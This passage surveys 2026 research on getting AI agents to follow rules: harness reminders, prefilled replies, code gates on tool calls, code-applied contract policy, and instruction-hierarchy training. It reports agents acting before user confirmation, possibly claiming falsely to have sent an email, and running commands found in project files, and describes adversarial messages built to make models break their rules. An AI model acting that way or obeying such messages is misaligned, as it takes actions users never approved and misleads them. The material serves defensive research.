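A system prompt gives all its instructions at the start, but the harness can repeat one when it applies. In *FIRE*, Agarwal and Jain (2026) tried this on coding agents that solve the hard part of a task and then lose the result. For example, an agent starts a server, confirms that it responds, and then ends its session, which shuts the server down. FIRE monitors the agent's commands. If the agent tries to finish while the server is still tied to its session, FIRE inserts an instruction to restart the server in a separate session and test it again. A few rules instead block a command, such as one that would open a damaged database before the agent has copied it.

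Three GPT-5.6 models attempted each of 87 command-line tasks twice, with and without these interventions. A task passes under pass@2 if at least one attempt succeeds, and under pass^2 only if both do.

| Model | pass@2 (%) | pass^2 (%) | Tasks with an intervention | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luna | 69.0 → 72.4 | 50.6 → 54.0 | 12 | −5.2% |
| Terra | 73.6 → 80.5 | 55.2 → 60.9 | 15 | +0.9% |
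| Sol | 86.2 → 87.4 | 64.4 → 73.6 | 81 | +47.7% |

The interventions mostly made Sol, the strongest of the three models, more consistent on tasks it could already do. It solved eight more tasks on both attempts, raising pass^2 by 9.2 points, but only one more on at least one attempt, raising pass@2 by 1.2 points.

The table can't show whether stronger models benefit more, because each model had its own set of rules. Sol's rules were much broader and intervened in nearly every task, which explains its higher cost. The gains are also uncertain, because the 95% intervals for the change in average success include zero for Luna and Terra and start at zero for Sol.

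Agarwal and Jain also tested whether the content of the reminders mattered or only the interruption. On 14 tasks that the rules covered, Terra passed 17 of 28 attempts with the real reminders, 11 with no reminders, and 10 with a general request to review its work at the same moments. It passed 11 when told on every task to verify its work, and 12 when told to reconsider it. The pass rate was 25 percentage points higher with the real reminders than with the general request, but with so few tasks the 95% interval runs from 7 to 46 points, and the p-value is 0.061.

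The effect on behaviour was clearer. Terra took the intended corrective step in 22 of 24 attempts with the real reminders and in 13 of 24 with the general ones. Only 12 of those 22 attempts passed, so taking the step was often not enough to pass.

In one experiment that used nearly the same rule on two models, the server reminder raised Sol's passes from 7 to 19 out of 21 attempts and Luna's from 11 to 19. A specific instruction at the right moment therefore worked about equally well on the strongest and weakest of the three models, although the experiment covered only seven tasks.

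Agarwal and Jain wrote their rules after studying failures on the same benchmark, so the results don't show how well the rules would work on new tasks. They also co-founded the company that develops the software.

### Writing the first words of the reply

Sun and colleagues found that a simple classifier can predict from a model's hidden states whether it needs a tool. Their method, Probe&Prefill, uses that prediction to write the first sentence of the model's reply. If the classifier is certain enough that no tool is needed, the reply begins "I can solve this directly without using a tool." Otherwise it begins "I need to use a tool for this question." The model continues from there. The developer can adjust how certain the classifier must be.

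Sun and colleagues' method reduced tool calls by 38% and accuracy by 1.7 points across six models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters. The instruction to use tools sparingly saved almost as many calls but lowered accuracy by 8.4 points. The method did better because it was more selective. It removed 0.66 calls per easy task and 0.24 per hard one, and accuracy on the hard tasks fell by only 0.8 points.

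Model size didn't determine how well the method worked. The Qwen models generally followed the opening sentence, while both Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, partly ignored it. For Llama, the researchers had to begin the reply in the required format, with the start of either a tool call or a final answer, which forced the model to continue with one or the other.

The method works only where the developer can read the model's hidden states and write the start of its reply, which usually means running an open model. The developer also needs a separate classifier for each model. The researchers trained theirs on 900 tasks.

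For the memory assistant, the developer would also need to train the classifier on messages labelled by whether they mention a known person. The existing classifier predicts whether a model can answer correctly without a tool, and a model can easily suggest a dinner without knowing who Priya is.

### Taking the decision out of the model's hands

Code is simpler for a trigger as visible as a name. The harness can compare each message with the names in the assistant's memory and run the search itself. The assistant then can't skip the search when the user writes "Priya", though a plain list of names would miss "my sister". Searching on every message would catch both but bring back over-triggering.

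Forcing a call can also help a model that has trouble with the format, as it did with Llama-3.1-8B in tests by Varlamov and colleagues. But a forced search doesn't make the assistant use the memory of the peanut allergy sensibly, and it retrieves other memories that the model may misuse.

A permission step blocks a tool call until a condition is met. *PROBE* (2026), which presents a method for auditing agents, describes an assistant that politely books the requested flight, but does so before the user has confirmed the itinerary and price. A harness can prevent this by refusing to run the booking tool until the user confirms.

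Writing such rules by hand takes time, so *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) uses a language model to turn a written policy into rules. Ordinary code then applies the rules to allow or block each tool call, with no model involved. The code relies only on tool results and the user's messages, so an agent can't get past it by claiming that the user agreed.

The researchers tested this on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. The table shows what share of the calls that changed a booking or an order broke the policy.

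| Agent model | Tasks | Without the gate (%) | With the gate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | Airline | 66.3 | 2.6 |
| Gemma-4-26B | Retail | 30.8 | 6.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Airline | 86.9 | 7.1 |

The first figure assumes a strict reading of the confirmation rule. It falls to 36.8% if the user can confirm a batch of changes at once. The larger model broke the policy more often than the smaller one, though they come from different families. With the gate, Llama made 28 calls that changed data, down from 413, yet it completed more of its tasks.

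Turning a policy into code can introduce new mistakes. The model turned an instruction to authenticate the user before any action into a rule that blocked every tool until authentication, including the two tools that perform it. Another rule required confirmation before the use of eight read-only tools, so the agent would have needed approval to check a flight's status. Automatic checks repaired or rejected 37% of the proposed airline rules and 13% of the retail ones for such faults.

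Even a rule that works as intended can block legitimate requests. In a separate banking test, the gate blocked payment of a genuine bill because the payee's account number appeared only in the bill. Success on ordinary banking tasks fell from 79.2% to 70.8%, although with only 16 tasks this could be chance. The gate also has no control over what the assistant says, so it could stop an unapproved email to Priya but couldn't stop the assistant from falsely claiming it had sent the email.

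Another model could judge each call instead. Yu and colleagues rebuilt one such system, in which a model reads the whole conversation before every change to the data. The system made simulated conversations take 74% longer on average.

### Letting code apply the rule

Some rules depend on the meaning of a text, which ordinary code can't interpret. *PolicyGuard* (Malik, Singh and Azad, 2026) divides contract review between a language model and code. The model answers narrow questions, such as whether the contract protects spoken information or requires written confirmation of it. Code then applies the company's policy to these answers to decide whether the contract complies.

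They tested 95 company guidelines on five confidentiality agreements, ten times each, with random sampling switched off. All the results below come from GPT-4.1.

| Method | pass^1 (%) | pass^10 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original guideline in the prompt | 76.1 | 69.1 |
| Original guideline and a more precise rule in the prompt | 84.4 | 79.3 |
| PolicyGuard | 93.4 | 92.1 |

More precise wording raised accuracy by 8.3 points, but the score still fell by 5.1 points when all ten runs had to be right. With PolicyGuard, which moves the final decision into code, the score fell by only 1.3 points, so this did more than better wording to make repeated decisions agree.

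The method also worked with smaller models. Malik and colleagues report F1 scores, which reflect both missed violations and false alarms. With PolicyGuard, Qwen3-8B scored 61.6%, the 14B version 67.2%, the 32B version 65.5% and Llama-3.3-70B 73.2%. GPT-4.1 scored 73.7% with PolicyGuard and 42.2% when it judged the contracts directly, so Qwen3-8B with PolicyGuard did better than GPT-4.1 without it.

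Malik and colleagues ran the consistency test only on GPT-4.1, so the smaller models may vary more between runs. They also tested document review, not an agent's actions. A developer could apply the same idea to the memory rule by asking a model only whether the message mentions a person, then having code run the search whenever the answer is yes. The assistant could still fail to recognise "my sister" as a mention of a person, but whenever it did recognise one, the search would run.

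### Training models to rank instructions

Companies that train models can address the problem that *Control Illusion* describes, in which a user's message overrides the system prompt. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) gives system messages the highest priority, followed by developer messages, user messages and tool results. OpenAI uses system messages for its own rules, so an outside developer's instructions come second.

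In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-5-Mini to follow this order of priority. Each training task gives the model a simple rule, such as answering only "Yes" or "No", and a lower-priority message that tries to make it break the rule. Another model writes, tests and revises these messages to make them more effective. A short program then checks whether the reply obeys the rule. The rules are easy to follow, so a failure usually means the model chose the wrong instruction.

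A model could score well on such tasks by refusing anything suspicious, so some tasks contain harmless requests that only look forbidden, and refusing them counts as a failure. The model's helpfulness score in safety-sensitive conversations was 77.3% when the researchers included these tasks in training and 61.3% when they left them out.

Training raised GPT-5-Mini's average score on 16 tests of conflicting instructions from 84.1% to 94.1%. Its score rose from 83% to 95% on conflicts between developer and user, the kind most relevant to a system prompt, but stayed at 86% on conflicts between system and developer messages. People who tried repeatedly to make the model break a rule succeeded on 36.2% of tasks before training and 11.7% afterwards. The trained model did modestly worse in ordinary conversation, where its win rate against the older o1 fell from 71% to 66%.

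The researchers also added safeguards outside the model, such as repeating the higher-priority instruction after the user's message. These often helped the original model. The trained model gained little from them and lost more of its general ability, and some safeguards made it less robust. Developers should therefore retest these safeguards after moving to a better-trained model.

GPT-5-Mini was the only model in that study. In *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts*, Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues (2026) trained two smaller open models on conflicts in which the system prompt and the user set entirely different tasks. OpenAI's data did not include this kind of conflict. For example, the system prompt tells the model to put tags around the user's message, while the user tells it to swap the uppercase and lowercase letters in the system prompt.

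Chen and colleagues measured performance with a conflict as a percentage of performance without one. Training raised this figure by 34.3 points for Qwen3.5-9B and by 19.4 for Gemma4-12B, which had started higher. Average performance on tasks without conflicts hardly changed. The gains extended to realistic tasks unlike the training examples. In one case, Qwen had tried to run an installation command it found in a project's files, but after training it asked the user first. The trained models were not tested against attacks designed to defeat them.

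This kind of training would do little to help a model follow the memory rule in its ordinary form. When the user asks what to cook for Priya, no instruction conflicts with the rule to search. The assistant has to notice that the question calls for a search, and neither study trained a model to act without being asked.

### Training models to handle different wordings

Training can also make a model less sensitive to phrasing. Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026), in *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, compared several ways of doing this on four models that had not yet learned to follow instructions. They trained each model on 48 sets of tasks and tested it on 11 others, using several wordings of each task rather than of a system prompt.

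The most reliable method for the small models, and one of the simplest, was to train on many wordings but use only one in each batch (the group of examples the model learns from in a single step). Different wordings often push the same parameters in opposite directions, so mixing them in a batch can cancel out part of what the model learns. The table compares this method with training on one wording per task. Scores measure how closely the answer's text matches the correct answer, from 0 to 1.

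| Model | Average wording, one trained | Average wording, many trained | Worst wording, one trained | Worst wording, many trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.514 | 0.563 | 0.308 | 0.449 |
| Llama3.2-1B | 0.479 | 0.534 | 0.210 | 0.363 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.634 | 0.653 | 0.416 | 0.462 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 0.639 | 0.645 | 0.519 | 0.493 |

The two small models' scores on their worst wording rose by about 0.15. Qwen3-8B's rose much less, and Llama3.1-8B's fell slightly. Five of the six methods that trained on many wordings lowered Llama3.1-8B's worst score. Model size may not be the only reason for the difference, because the researchers updated all the parameters of the small models but trained only a small set of added parameters for the larger ones.

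Two more elaborate methods reward a model for treating different wordings alike, one by comparing its output probabilities and the other by comparing its hidden states. They rarely beat simply training on varied wordings. The output-probability method made those probabilities more alike in the Llama models during training, but that advantage disappeared on new tasks. The hidden-state method kept its effect on hidden states on new tasks when the prompt was followed by its correct answer, but had little or no advantage on the prompt alone. Averaged over the four models, the gap between the best and worst wordings still amounted to 40% to 57% of performance, depending on the method. A developer using one of these models would still have to test the wording of each instruction.
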